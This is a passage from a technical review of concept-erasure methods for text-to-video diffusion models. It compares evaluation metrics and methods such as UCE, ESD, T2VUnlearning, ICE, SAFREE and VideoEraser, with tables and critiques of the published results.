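The reactivation gap measures unevenness across frames, so a model that can no longer draw anything recognisable has a small gap because it scores evenly low in every frame. Among the versions of their method that Li and colleagues tested, the single adapter that badly damaged the generator had the smallest gap (0.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the full method).

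The same average gap can also come from very different sets of clips. Li and colleagues' object benchmark has nine usable classes with 25 clips each, or 225 clips. An average gap of 2.7 points could mean that about seven clips have a gap of 90 points each, like the brief clip, and the rest have none. It could also mean that every clip has a gap of 2.7 points, which no viewer would notice. Publishing the number of clips with a high peak would distinguish the two cases.

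Clip length also affects the gap. If the concept is fully present for exactly four frames, the gap is 0.76 in a 17-frame clip and 0.95 in an 81-frame clip, although the viewer sees the concept for a quarter of a second in both.

The drift rate is calculated only over clips with a clean opening, so a weak method and a strong one can have the same rate. Suppose a weak method produces five clean openings in 100 clips, and the concept returns in one of the five. A strong method produces clean openings in all 100 clips, and the concept returns in 20. Both have a drift rate of 20%, but the concept appears somewhere in 96 of the weak method's clips and in 20 of the strong method's.

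Better erasure can raise the drift rate. If a method cleans the first two frames of the full clip in the example, the clip mean falls from 1.00 to 0.90, but the clip now enters the denominator as a case of drift, and the rate rises from 50% to 67%. This matters for Fan and colleagues' finding that a version of their method trained only on the first frame drifts much more than the full method. Training on the first frame should produce many clean openings, including in clips that the method otherwise fails to clean. The comparison is fair only if both versions produce clean openings about equally often.

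The opening tenth of an 81-frame clip is eight frames, or half a second at 16 frames per second, and the opening tenth of a 17-frame clip is one or two frames. A 17-frame clip therefore needs only one or two clean frames to be included in the drift rate.

### A protocol that allows a few bad frames

Chen and Feng's Video Unlearning Evaluation Framework (VUEF) is a compromise between averages and any-frame leakage. It samples 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and counts the clip as a failure if at least four are hits. It also reports the any-frame rate and the share of sampled frames that are hits.

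The rule produces few false alarms if errors in different frames are independent. At an error rate of 1% per frame, it would fail about one in 60,000 clean clips. But four errors can easily occur together if, say, an oddly shaped cloud stays in view for a second.

In exchange, the rule misses short returns of the concept. The brief clip passes because sampling catches only one or two of its bad frames. In an 81-frame clip, the samples are five or six frames apart, so the concept can stay in view for 21 frames, or 1.3 seconds, without appearing in a fourth sample. A return confined to latent frame 2, which covers visible frames 2 to 5, falls between the first two samples, so the any-frame rate misses it too.

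Chen and Feng tested five targets: nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. They compared their sampling-time method, SIRUS, with VideoEraser on CogVideoX and with the low-rank refusal vector on Open-Sora 2.0. The table shows averages over the five targets. The first two columns of figures and the last are calculated from their published rates.

| Method | Clips that fail | Clips with any hit | Frames with a hit | Share of frames hit in affected clips |
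|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 29.6% | 41.2% | 25.7% | 62% |
| VideoEraser | 55.6% | 62.8% | 47.2% | 75% |
| Refusal vector | 72.4% | 75.6% | 69.8% | 92% |

The last column divides the share of frames with a hit by the share of clips with any hit. In all three rows, the typical failure in these tests is that the method leaves the concept in most frames of the affected clip. Clips with only one to three hits make up 28% of the affected clips for SIRUS, 11% for VideoEraser and 4% for the refusal vector. Brief reappearances seem to make up more of the failures as erasure gets stronger, although some of these hits may be false alarms.

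Church scenes show how much the choice of rule can matter. 48% of SIRUS's church clips pass, compared with 34% of VideoEraser's. But 74% of SIRUS's church clips contain at least one hit, compared with 76% of VideoEraser's. All the clip rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 clips per target, so this 2-point difference would be a single clip. SIRUS shortens the church's appearances, but it removes the church completely about as rarely as VideoEraser does.

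VUEF also checks how well erasure preserves the rest of the clip by comparing it with the unedited model's clip for the same prompt. Chen and Feng measure the visual difference between matching frames, the overlap between the types of object a detector finds in them, and how well each clip fits the prompt with the target's name deleted. For nudity they add person retention, the share of frames with a person in the unedited clip that still have one after erasure. The rest of the framework covers picture quality, resistance to prompts written to get around the erasure, and time and memory use.

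A method can improve its score on every leakage measure by removing people from the video, a failure that person retention detects. On nudity, T2VUnlearning has hits in fewer frames than SIRUS (10.5% compared with 15.9%), but it keeps a person in only 33.4% of the relevant frames, compared with 78.5% for SIRUS. With the evasive prompts, only 2% of T2VUnlearning's clips fail, but only 9.5% of the frames keep their person. Perfect retention is unrealistic, since any intervention changes the picture somewhat. Even the refusal vector, which leaves nudity in 65.5% of frames, keeps only 81.2% of people.

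The visual difference between matching frames has the reverse problem, because a method that changes nothing gets the best score. The refusal vector has the smallest difference of the three methods in the table (0.460, compared with 0.643 for SIRUS) and also removes the least.

### Choosing measures for a purpose

When any appearance of a concept is harmful, as with sexual content, evaluations should report any-frame leakage as the main figure. They should measure it on every frame rather than a sample, at the clip length users will generate, and include the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless clips of the same length. They should also report person retention, because otherwise a method can score well by removing people.

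For an artist's style, the overall amount matters more than a brief reappearance, and a style usually fills the whole frame for the whole clip. The clip mean or the frame-averaged rate is enough, provided that the paper also reports scores for the unedited model and for footage in no particular style. The any-frame rate adds little. For Van Gogh, for example, SIRUS and the refusal vector both have hits in 10% of clips and just under 7% of frames.

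Objects and celebrities fall between these cases. A company that wants its logo erased might tolerate it in a frame or two if no viewer would notice. A rule like Chen and Feng's would suit this, but the limit should be a duration, such as a quarter of a second, because four of 16 sampled frames cover different lengths of time in different clip formats.

To test whether a method suppresses the concept evenly along the clip, a researcher needs the clip mean, the peak frame, the gap, and a check that the generator still works. Testing whether the concept returns after a clean start requires the drift rate, the share of clips with a clean opening, and the unedited model's clip from the same noise.

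## Carrying image-model erasure into video models

*Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Tan, 2025; preprint 2024) describes one of the earliest attempts to erase a concept from a text-to-video model. Liu and Tan removed the concept from the text encoder, then ran the video model with the altered encoder and an unchanged denoiser.

### Reusing an unlearned text encoder

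Liu and Tan picked two generators that use the same text encoder, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the video model LaVie. All the training takes place on the image side:

1. Stable Diffusion generates four pictures of the target, for example the Eiffel Tower.
2. The training program adds noise to the pictures and measures how well the image model predicts that noise when it is given the target's name.
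3. It changes the encoder's weights in the direction that makes the prediction worse (gradient ascent) and keeps the denoiser frozen.
4. It repeats this for five passes over the four pictures, two at a time, which makes ten small updates.
5. LaVie loads the altered encoder.

The procedure takes about 100 seconds on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card. Afterwards, the words "Eiffel Tower" produce vectors that no longer represent the tower, and LaVie's denoiser generates video from these new vectors. In the published clips, a butterfly that had flown around the tower flies alone, Snoopy becomes the shadow of a wolf, and a man in a space suit no longer has Elon Musk's face. Training on only two pictures turned the Eiffel Tower into an electricity pylon.

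The training pictures also determine which meaning of a word the model loses. The prompt "A person is dancing jazz" still produced a dancer after the model was trained on pictures of saxophones and music performances, but it produced a saxophonist after training on pictures of dancers.

Liu and Tan published example clips but no scores, because they knew of no suitable metric. Their paper gives no estimate of how often the concept survives or whether it returns for a few frames. They report that erasing the Eiffel Tower damaged a neighbouring concept, turning the Tokyo Tower into a generic building. They also say that the method cannot remove a dance routine or an acrobatic move, which are hard to express in still images.

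This approach requires an image model that uses the same text encoder as the video model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, which Wan and CogVideoX do not use. In HunyuanVideo, an unlearned CLIP could change only the summary vector, and the language model's output would still contain the description of the tower. A developer could unlearn umT5 by backpropagating through Wan, but each update would then require running a video model, which is the computation Liu and Tan set out to avoid.

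The frozen denoiser is another weakness because it can still generate the tower, so anyone who swaps the original, publicly available encoder back in recovers the concept. Researchers have still pursued this approach for image models. *TEA* (2026) describes an image method that changes only the text encoder and trains in about 5 seconds, and reports that 1.14% of black-box attacks against it succeed.

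### Three image methods

UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, calculates new weights directly instead of training them. It edits the matrices W that turn text vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. For a target with text vector c, a harmless substitute c* and a list of phrases p to preserve, it chooses the new matrix W′ that minimises

s × ‖W′c − Wc*‖² + q × Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖² + λ × ‖W′ − W‖²

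The first term makes the target's name act like the substitute, the second leaves the listed phrases alone, and the third keeps the matrix close to the original. Because every term is quadratic, one matrix inversion gives the exact minimum. The edit takes about 2 seconds on an image model, according to *TEA*. It is also a compromise by design. With nothing on the preserve list and a target vector of squared length n,

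W′c = (λ × Wc + s × n × Wc*) / (λ + s × n)

Li and colleagues use an edit of this type as one stage of their method, with s = 1 and λ = 0.5. At these settings, a vector of squared length 1 moves two thirds of the way to the substitute, and a vector of squared length 10 moves 95% of the way.

ESD (Gandikota et al., 2023) fine-tunes the model towards the negative-guidance target described earlier. Its ESD-x version updates only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the target. ESD-u updates the other layers, so it can suppress a concept that the prompt never mentions, but those layers affect every image. *TEA* puts ESD's training time at 0.7 hours.

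MACE combines the two approaches to erase many concepts at once. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes MACE's first step as a regression like UCE's, which maps each target phrase to a surrogate and holds a list of retained phrases in place. MACE then trains one LoRA adapter per target in the cross-attention layers to reduce the attention that the target's words receive in the image region showing the target. Finally, it merges the adapters into one set of weights.

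### The image methods on Wan2.1

Li and colleagues applied these methods directly to Wan2.1-1.3B and scored nine kinds of object with the restricted classifier described earlier. They measured Fréchet video distance (FVD) on everyday prompts unrelated to the targets. The two percentage columns are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Object presence (0–100) | Share of presence removed | FVD | Rise in FVD |
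|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 77.8 | – | 147.3 | – |
| UCE | 71.6 | 8% | 181.2 | 23% |
| ESD-x | 66.4 | 15% | 220.7 | 50% |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | 18% | 253.9 | 72% |
| MACE | 54.0 | 31% | 210.1 | 43% |

The same methods do far better on images. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2026) reports a score of 78.2 for unedited Stable Diffusion on the ten Imagenette classes, almost the same starting point. ESD-u reduced the score to 12.6 and UCE to 2.6.

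However, the two comparisons are not equivalent, because the image test erased one class at a time, whereas Li and colleagues required a single model to forget all the classes together. That would favour MACE, which did remove the most. They also list settings only for their own method, so it is unclear how much they tuned the image methods. The experiment shows that the image methods fail when applied unchanged, but a careful adaptation might do better.

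One pattern did carry over from Stable Diffusion to Wan2.1, where ESD-u again damaged unrelated content more than UCE. On Stable Diffusion, ESD-u lowered accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep from 78.2 to 63.2, while accuracy with UCE was 79.8. On Wan2.1, ESD-u did the most damage to unrelated clips and UCE the least.

### Why so little was removed

Fan and colleagues write that earlier erasure techniques struggle to generalise across architectures and cannot handle video effectively. According to *T2VUnlearning*, this is because methods like UCE edit cross-attention layers, which recent video models lack. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo do lack them, but Wan2.1 has cross-attention in every block, and UCE still reduced object presence there by only 8%.

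This kind of edit is also possible in models without cross-attention layers. In HunyuanVideo-1.5, Li and colleagues edited the key and value matrices of the text stream. In CogVideoX, they calculated the edit from text tokens, although video tokens pass through the same matrices. Their full method, which uses these edits as its first stage, cut object presence on five classes from 81.5 to 6.3 on CogVideoX-2B and from 72.6 to 9.2 on HunyuanVideo-1.5.

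Wan2.1's design makes UCE's weak result more puzzling, because the prompt can influence the clip only through the cross-attention keys and values. If an edit gave a parachute prompt the same keys and values as an empty-sky prompt, the denoiser would receive no information about the parachute. UCE must therefore have left most of the prompt's signal intact.

The text encoder is a plausible cause. As with the motion phrases discussed earlier, an edit calculated from the name alone may miss part of what the encoder produces for that name in a full sentence. The encodings of neighbouring words may also carry some of the name's meaning.

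Li and colleagues' published settings allow a rough estimate of the mismatch. Part of their method compares each prompt with the bare name of a concept, token by token in umT5's output, and takes the best match as the score. Identical vectors would score 1. The threshold for golf balls, 0.320, is midway between the typical scores of golf-ball prompts and of other prompts. A second setting, 0.067, is a quarter of the gap between those two scores, so the gap is about 0.27 and golf-ball prompts typically score about 0.45. In the simplest case, an edit that redirects only the bare name's direction would leave most of a vector with that score unchanged. A small network processes the vectors again before they reach the matrices that UCE edits, so the mismatch there could be larger or smaller.

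This explanation is incomplete too, because UCE works well in Stable Diffusion, whose CLIP encoder also mixes each word with the words before it. The explanation holds only if umT5 mixes words more thoroughly than CLIP does, or if the video prompts contain more context than the image prompts. Li and colleagues did not run the same comparison on CLIP.

The added time axis explains little of the failure to remove objects. UCE left average object presence at 71.6, so the objects were still there in most frames rather than returning in a few. Li and colleagues' own method removed most of the object presence even when it suppressed every frame equally.

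Disrupted temporal processing may explain the damage better. Wan2.1's self-attention links all frames, and ESD-u retrains it among other layers, so ESD-u can disturb motion on every prompt. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in unpublished pilot runs, where a closed-form edit to the feed-forward layers, which also process video tokens, degraded motion on neutral prompts.

Training on a longer clip also takes more compute. One of *VideoEraser*'s arguments against fine-tuning is that video models generate keyframes and need other models to fill in the frames between them. That describes older systems better than current backbones, which denoise the whole clip at once. Published training times are 2 to 4 hours per concept on a single GPU, which is longer than the 0.7 hours for ESD on images but still practical.

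ESD's training objective isn't the obstacle either. Li and colleagues trained adapters on Wan2.1 with the same negative-guidance target, using descriptive prompts, one adapter per concept and extra loss terms. Without any closed-form edit, these adapters reduced object presence to 17.1, compared with 63.5 for the better ESD version, so the difference must come from the training details.

### Rebuilding ESD for video

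Xiaoyu Ye and colleagues describe *T2VUnlearning* as the first erasure method to fine-tune the video model itself. They kept ESD's objective but changed other parts of the method. In their early experiments, a model trained to unlearn "beagle dog" could still generate one when the prompt was "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Long prompts are normal for video models because developers usually have a language model expand the user's request.

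Training works as in ESD, but the training clips come from detailed prompts. A version of LLaMA 3 without safety restrictions generates these prompts, which include the target concept and follow a caption style suited to the backbone. Training adjusts small adapters instead of the backbone's weights, and two penalties limit the damage to other concepts.

The adapters sit after every full-attention layer and have an inner width of 128. They change only the video tokens.

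Detailed prompts create a new problem. If every training clip of a beagle also shows grass, the model may forget lawns. Ye and colleagues therefore use the model's own attention to find where the target is. They average the attention scores between each video token and the words for the target, then apply a threshold to get a mask M, which is 1 where the target seems to be and 0 elsewhere. The localization penalty is

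L_loc = average over layers of ‖adapter output × (1 − M)‖²

For example, suppose four video tokens have attention scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.3. The mask is then 1, 1, 0, 0. If the adapter's outputs are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is the sum of the squares of the last two, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Training pushes the adapter's outputs for those two tokens toward zero.

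This mask could cause temporal leakage. If the model's attention to the word "beagle" is low in some frames that show the dog, the penalty would tend to weaken the adapter's effect there. Ye and colleagues did not test for this. The flat reactivation curves that Xie and colleagues measured for parachutes under T2VUnlearning show no sign of it, at least in 17-frame clips.

The preservation penalty deals with related concepts that disappear along with the target. Training picks one such concept, such as "person" when erasing nudity, and penalises any difference between the adapted and the original model's predictions for it. The full objective is

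L = L_unlearn + α × L_loc + β × L_pre

On HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues set both α and β to 5. On CogVideoX they set α to 1 and β to 0, which switches off the preservation penalty. They set the erasure strength η to 3 for nudity and 5 for faces on HunyuanVideo, and to 7 for every concept on CogVideoX. In the earlier negative-guidance example, η = 7 would give a target of −1.8, compared with 0.2 for η = 2.

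### What T2VUnlearning removes

For nudity, Ye and colleagues used two main prompt sets. "Gen" contains detailed prompts written by a language model, and Ring-A-Bell contains short prompts for explicit artwork. They generated 49 frames per prompt and measured the percentage of frames in which NudeNet found any nudity-related label.

| Prompts and backbone | Unedited | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
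|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen, CogVideoX-2B | 57.10 | 36.00 | 32.43 | 19.73 |
| Gen, CogVideoX-5B | 61.80 | 46.35 | 35.12 | 16.47 |
| Gen, HunyuanVideo | 78.08 | 55.35 | 48.37 | 12.73 |
| Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | 30.25 | 11.75 | 14.23 | 6.97 |
| Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-5B | 42.50 | 14.91 | 10.64 | 2.74 |
| Ring-A-Bell, HunyuanVideo | 69.85 | 56.73 | 50.48 | 20.71 |

T2VUnlearning has the lowest rate in every row. Ye and colleagues report "removing over 76% of nudity content", which is roughly the average of the six reductions. These range from 65% to 94%. On HunyuanVideo, it removed more than 80% of NudeNet's detections for sexually explicit prompts written by people.

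As described earlier, these frame-averaged rates don't show how nudity is distributed across clips. HunyuanVideo's Gen set has 50 prompts, so its 12.73% could mean nudity throughout about six clips or in about six frames of every clip.

The ablation on HunyuanVideo is the most informative part of the paper. It reports Object Class, a score from the video benchmark VBench that measures how reliably the model still generates ordinary objects named in the prompt.

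| Version | Frames with nudity (%) | Object Class |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.08 | 88.57 |
| Full method, η = 3 | 12.73 | 87.00 |
| Without detailed prompts | 50.69 | 86.23 |
| Without localization | 0.45 | 81.84 |
| Without preservation | 8.37 | 68.37 |
| Full method, η = 1 | 37.92 | – |
| Full method, η = 7 | 1.22 | 73.52 |

Most of the removal comes from using detailed prompts. Without them, the model still shows nudity in half the frames, which supports the idea that an edit based on the bare name misses the concept in context. The preservation penalty protects ordinary objects but slightly weakens removal, so leaving it out for CogVideoX probably did harm.

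The case for localization is weaker. Dropping it almost eliminates nudity and lowers Object Class by about five points. Raising η to 7 removes a similar amount of nudity but lowers Object Class by more than 13 points. The two nudity rates, 0.45% and 1.22%, correspond to 11 and 30 frames. Either count could come from a single clip, so we can't tell from them which version removes more. But for sexual content, a developer might well prefer the version without localization to the one Ye and colleagues recommend.

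Objects were harder to remove cleanly. Ye and colleagues erased each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn from CogVideoX-2B and generated 17-frame clips from 20 prompts per class. The classifier ranked the erased class first in 7.6% of frames, compared with 78.4% before erasure, 51.4% under negative prompting and 38.4% under SAFREE. But it still ranked the erased class in its top five in 22.9% of frames, and in 60% of frames when that class was churches.

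The recognition rate for the nine classes the model was supposed to keep also fell by nearly a third, from 78.4% to 54.0%. Ye and colleagues call this comparable to the sampling-time methods, which is true of SAFREE (53.5%) but not of negative prompting (65.4%). Erasing the garbage truck worked completely but left the other classes with the lowest recognition rate, 42.0%. All these runs had the preservation penalty switched off.

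For faces, they erased one of five public figures at a time and measured similarity to reference photographs for all five. The table shows averages over the five targets.

| Backbone | Unedited | Erased person | Other four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.385 | 0.116 | 0.254 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.380 |

HunyuanVideo, the only backbone trained with the preservation penalty, preserved the other faces much better. Some failures don't show in the averages. Joe Biden's similarity on HunyuanVideo fell only from 0.399 to 0.299. Erasing him worked on CogVideoX-5B, but it also cut the average similarity for the other four faces from 0.40 to 0.15.

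Most later work uses T2VUnlearning as a baseline, with mixed results. On Wan2.1, Li and colleagues found that it reduced object presence from 77.8 to 65.7, a much smaller reduction than Ye and colleagues report on CogVideoX-2B.

### A one-shot edit for images and video

Das Biswas and colleagues returned to the closed-form approach and looked for a place to apply it that exists in both kinds of model. Their method, Instant Concept Erasure (ICE), edits a model in 22 seconds and needs no training. They presented it as a poster in the Findings track of the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026.

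ICE starts by encoding a few phrases about the target, such as "photo of" and "painting of" followed by its name. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the resulting vectors point and the strength σ of each. ICE gives each direction a weight

weight = 2σ / (σ + largest σ)

so strengths of 10, 5 and 1 become weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.18. The weighted directions form an operator E that extracts the target's part of any text vector. A second operator, K, does the same for the empty prompt, which stands for everything the model should keep.

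Removing E outright would also remove whatever the target shares with other concepts. For example, the vectors for "Van Gogh" also carry the general idea of a painting. ICE calculates the overlap as

O = 2 × E × (E + K)⁺ × K

where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that works even when an exact one does not exist. It then looks for the part of a text vector x that is as close as possible to xE while containing as little as possible of the overlap. This problem has an exact solution:

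removed part = x × E × (I + O × Oᵀ)⁻¹

The final step builds the subtraction of this part into a weight matrix. In Stable Diffusion, ICE changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention. CogVideoX has no cross-attention to edit, so ICE changes the text projection layer before the first transformer block instead. This layer is a suitable substitute because it processes only text.

The protection for shared content is weaker than the description suggests. For a direction that belongs fully to both the target and the empty prompt, E = K = 1, so the overlap is 2 × 1 × ½ × 1 = 1 and the formula removes 1 / (1 + 1), or half, of that direction. Elsewhere, Das Biswas and colleagues describe the operator they apply as E − O, which would remove none of it. Whichever version they ran, the method still seems to work on images. On Stable Diffusion, it reduced accuracy on the erased class to 1.3,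 while accuracy on the other classes was 80.3, slightly above the original model's 78.2.

For video, they tested five kinds of unsafe content on CogVideoX-5B with 296 prompts from the SafeSora dataset. GPT-4o judged whether each clip was unsafe based on 16 of its frames. The table gives the percentage of clips judged unsafe.

| Category | Unedited | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
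| Violence | 80.12 | 59.03 | 35.50 | 36.50 |
| Terrorism | 76.00 | 56.00 | 42.15 | 42.10 |
| Racism | 73.33 | 64.44 | 39.00 | 38.90 |
| Sexual content | 75.75 | 30.30 | 42.00 | 39.30 |
| Animal abuse | 92.59 | 48.14 | 40.20 | 39.90 |

Das Biswas and colleagues claim that ICE has the lowest rate in all five categories, but in their own figures T2VUnlearning has a lower rate for violence, and SAFREE's rate for sexual content is nine points lower. In the other three categories, ICE's rate is at most 0.3 points below T2VUnlearning's.

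Differences that small should not be possible with one verdict per prompt. The unedited and SAFREE columns fit category sizes of 166, 25, 45, 33 and 27 prompts, which add up to 296. With 25 terrorism prompts, each verdict changes the rate by four percentage points, so a rate can be 40% or 44% but not 42.10%. The T2VUnlearning and ICE columns must come from repeated runs or a different way of counting. The supplement describes a single yes-or-no check per clip and does not explain the difference.

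If the figures are right, ICE matches a method that takes about four hours to train on the same backbone. But both still leave more than a third of the clips unsafe in every category.

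## Suppressing a concept during sampling

The methods covered so far change some of the model's weights. Another family leaves the weights alone and changes how the model generates each clip. These methods can edit the encoded prompt before it reaches the denoiser, alter the guidance formula that combines the denoiser's predictions, or do both. Whoever runs the model can choose a new target concept for every clip.

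### Negative prompting

Ordinary guidance compares the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for an empty prompt. Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt with the name of the target concept:

guided v = v(concept) + w × (v(prompt) − v(concept))

The user supplies the unwanted words, and the same formula applies at every denoising step and in every frame. The model still makes two predictions per step, so a clip takes no longer to generate. The formula can be rearranged to show how it differs from ordinary guidance:

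guided v = ordinary guided v − (w − 1) × (v(concept) − v(empty))

At a guidance weight of 5, it subtracts four times the concept's effect. In the earlier example, v(empty) was 1.0 and v(concept) was 1.4, so it subtracts 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, whatever the prompt. For an unrelated prompt whose prediction is also 1.0, the guided value falls from 1.0 to −0.6, which is a large change to a clip that did not need to change. For a prompt that consists of the concept's name, the guided value falls from 3.0 to 1.4, which is the model's prediction for the concept without guidance.

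*VideoEraser* identifies the second case as a weakness against adversarial prompts, which attackers write to get around an erasure. If such a prompt produces the same prediction as the negative prompt, the difference in the first formula becomes zero and sampling moves towards the concept.

Losing the amplification can still be enough to suppress a concept, because a model without guidance follows its prompt only loosely. On AnimateDiff, a video model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative prompting cut an image classifier's average confidence that the erased object was present from 77.4 to 10.9 out of 100, across ten objects. It was much less effective on violent, sexual and other unsafe scenes, where GPT-4o's average rating of how unsafe the clips were fell only from 72.9 to 68.8.

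### SAFREE

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu et al., 2024) edits the encoded prompt. The user supplies a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors span a subspace, which contains all their weighted sums. Any other vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it.

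SAFREE uses this split as follows:

1. It leaves out one token of the prompt, averages the vectors of the others and measures the length of the average's remainder. A longer remainder means that the omitted token was pulling the prompt towards the concept.
2. It repeats this for every token and flags a token if its length is more than 1% above the average for the others.
3. It replaces each flagged token with P(prompt) × (I − P(concept)) × token. The first operation, on the right, removes the part inside the concept's subspace. The second projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's own vectors, to keep the sentence coherent.
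4. It uses the edited tokens for a limited number of denoising steps and the original tokens for the rest.

The second projection in step 3 can bring back some of the concept, because the prompt's own space usually overlaps with the concept's subspace.

The step limit in step 4 is 10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity), rounded, where the similarity is the cosine between the original and projected prompts and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The limit is 5 if the projection barely changes the prompt and 7 if it leaves the prompt at right angles to the original. The limit can therefore hardly adapt, although Yoon and colleagues present it as an adaptive control. If the steps count from the start of sampling, the edit covers only about the first seventh of a 50-step run, and the original prompt, including the word "parachute", guides all the later steps. Another component, inside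 the denoiser, weakens features linked to the flagged text according to their frequency.

SAFREE's text edit uses the same edited tokens for every frame, so it cannot adapt to a concept that is stronger in one part of the clip than in another.

The 1% threshold also becomes harder to reach as prompts get longer, because each token has less influence on the average. If leaving out a token doesn't change the vectors of the others, a token in a 10-token prompt is flagged when its remainder, measured along the average remainder, is about 9% shorter than average. Under the same assumption, a token in a 101-token prompt must have no remainder in that direction, which is nearly impossible for a real word. Video prompts tend to be long, so this could matter more for video than for images.

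Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, trace a different problem to the text encoder. CLIP tends to give separate ideas separate directions, so removing one direction can remove one idea. T5, the type of encoder CogVideoX uses, spreads meaning across the sentence. In the prompt "A woman naked posing for a photo shoot", the vector for "woman" also carries some of the meaning of "naked", but SAFREE does not flag that vector. Even when Nguyen and Patel made SAFREE project every token, it added only partial clothing.

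They also found that much of SAFREE's success on the image model Stable Diffusion 3 came from negative prompting, which SAFREE also used. On five sets of prompts that elicit nudity, the projection alone achieved only 12% to 33% of the reduction in unsafe images that the two achieved together. On one of these sets, I2P, 31.9% of the unedited model's images were unsafe, compared with 30.0% with the projection alone and 16.4% with both. On FLUX, an image model without a negative prompt, SAFREE only reduced the rate from 38.6% to 37.8%.

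Wan's umT5 encoder belongs to the same family as T5, so the projection may be equally weak there, but Nguyen and Patel ran this ablation only on images. When a video paper reports a SAFREE score, readers should check whether the test included a negative prompt.

SAFREE can be inconsistent even with a CLIP encoder. On AnimateDiff, it cut the classifier's confidence in chain saws from 65.6 to 0.01 but left the confidence in golf balls at 99.99.

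### VideoEraser's prompt edit

VideoEraser (EMNLP 2025) combines a prompt edit with a new guidance formula. It takes the user's prompt and the name of the concept to erase as inputs. For unsafe content, it takes a list of phrases instead of a name.

The prompt edit closely follows SAFREE's. VideoEraser encodes the prompt with one token masked, averages the token vectors, and measures how far the average lies from the target's direction. It flags the token if masking it increases this distance by at least 1%. The flagged token then becomes

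edited token = P(prompt) × (I − P(concept)) × token

Unlike SAFREE, VideoEraser builds each projection from a single vector, the average of either the prompt's tokens or the target's tokens. The last projection therefore turns every flagged token into a scaled copy of the average of the prompt's tokens.

For example, suppose vectors have only two numbers, the concept's direction is (1, 0), the prompt's average is (0.6, 0.8) and a flagged token is (1, 0.2). Removing the concept leaves (0, 0.2), and projecting this onto the average gives (0.096, 0.128). The token's component along the concept's direction falls from 1 to 0.096, and some remains because the average still contains some of the concept. The edit also erases differences between flagged tokens, since "garbage" and "truck" would both become multiples of the same vector.

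The result depends heavily on the 1% threshold. In a test that erased garbage trucks, lowering the threshold to 0.1% reduced the classifier's score for nine unrelated objects from 58.7 to 18.3, presumably because the lower threshold flagged many harmless words. Raising it to 5% left the score for unrelated objects unchanged, but the score for garbage trucks rose from 3.9 to 13.2.

### VideoEraser's guidance

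The second stage changes the guidance formula. With prompt′ for the edited prompt,

guided v = v(empty) + w × [(v(prompt′) − v(empty)) − μ × (v(concept) − v(empty))]

Negative prompting is the special case in which μ is always (w − 1)/w and the prompt is unedited. VideoEraser instead recalculates μ at every step:

D = average over all frames of |v(prompt′) − v(concept)|

μ = 1000 × (t / T) × D if D is at most 1, and 0 otherwise

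Here t is the current step, counted from the start of sampling, and T is the total number of steps. If D is above 1, the prompt is probably unrelated to the target, so suppression switches off. Otherwise μ starts at zero and tends to grow during sampling, which protects the layout set in the early steps. A momentum term also carries over part of the corrections from earlier steps.

The published formula undermines *VideoEraser*'s claim that μ keeps the suppression active against an adversarial prompt whose prediction matches the concept's. When the predictions match, D is zero, so μ is also zero, and the formula reduces to ordinary guidance towards the concept. In the running example, this gives 3.0, which is worse than the 1.4 from negative prompting.

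Because of the factor of 1,000, only a near-perfect match would cause this. Halfway through sampling, a D of 0.002 already gives μ = 1, enough to cancel the concept's effect. A D of 0.2 would give μ = 100 and overwhelm the rest of the prompt. Either typical differences are tiny or the code limits μ, but the published algorithm doesn't include such a limit.

To keep frames consistent, VideoEraser averages over them in D, which gives the whole clip a single μ at each step. The strength of the correction is therefore the same in every frame, although the correction itself varies with the concept's effect on each frame's prediction. If the target belongs in only two of 16 frames, the other 14 mostly determine μ. This is close to the uniform suppression that Li and colleagues link to temporal leakage. The only evidence for the mechanism is a visual comparison of clips of Elon Musk roller skating,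 with and without the consistency terms.

### What VideoEraser removes

The main tests use 16-frame AnimateDiff clips and are scored from 0 to 100. For objects, the score is a classifier's confidence. For styles and celebrities, it is how often GPT-4o or a face detector picks the right name. For unsafe content, GPT-4o rates each clip. "Others" are concepts of the same kind that the model should still produce.

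| Test | Unedited | SAFREE | Negative prompting | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, target | 77.4 | 45.0 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Ten objects, others | 71.8 | 44.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Five styles, target | 93.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| Five styles, others | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Five celebrities, target | 59.6 | 51.8 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| Five celebrities, others | 63.3 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
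| Unsafe content | 72.9 | 48.9 | 68.8 | 37.9 |

VideoEraser removes objects and celebrities well, but it also lowers the scores for other objects by 16% and for other celebrities by 24%. Styles are much harder to remove. GPT-4o still picked the erased painter for 55% of clips, compared with about 20% by chance, and for 80% when the target was Picasso. The paper acknowledges that the method works less well on abstract concepts than on concrete ones.

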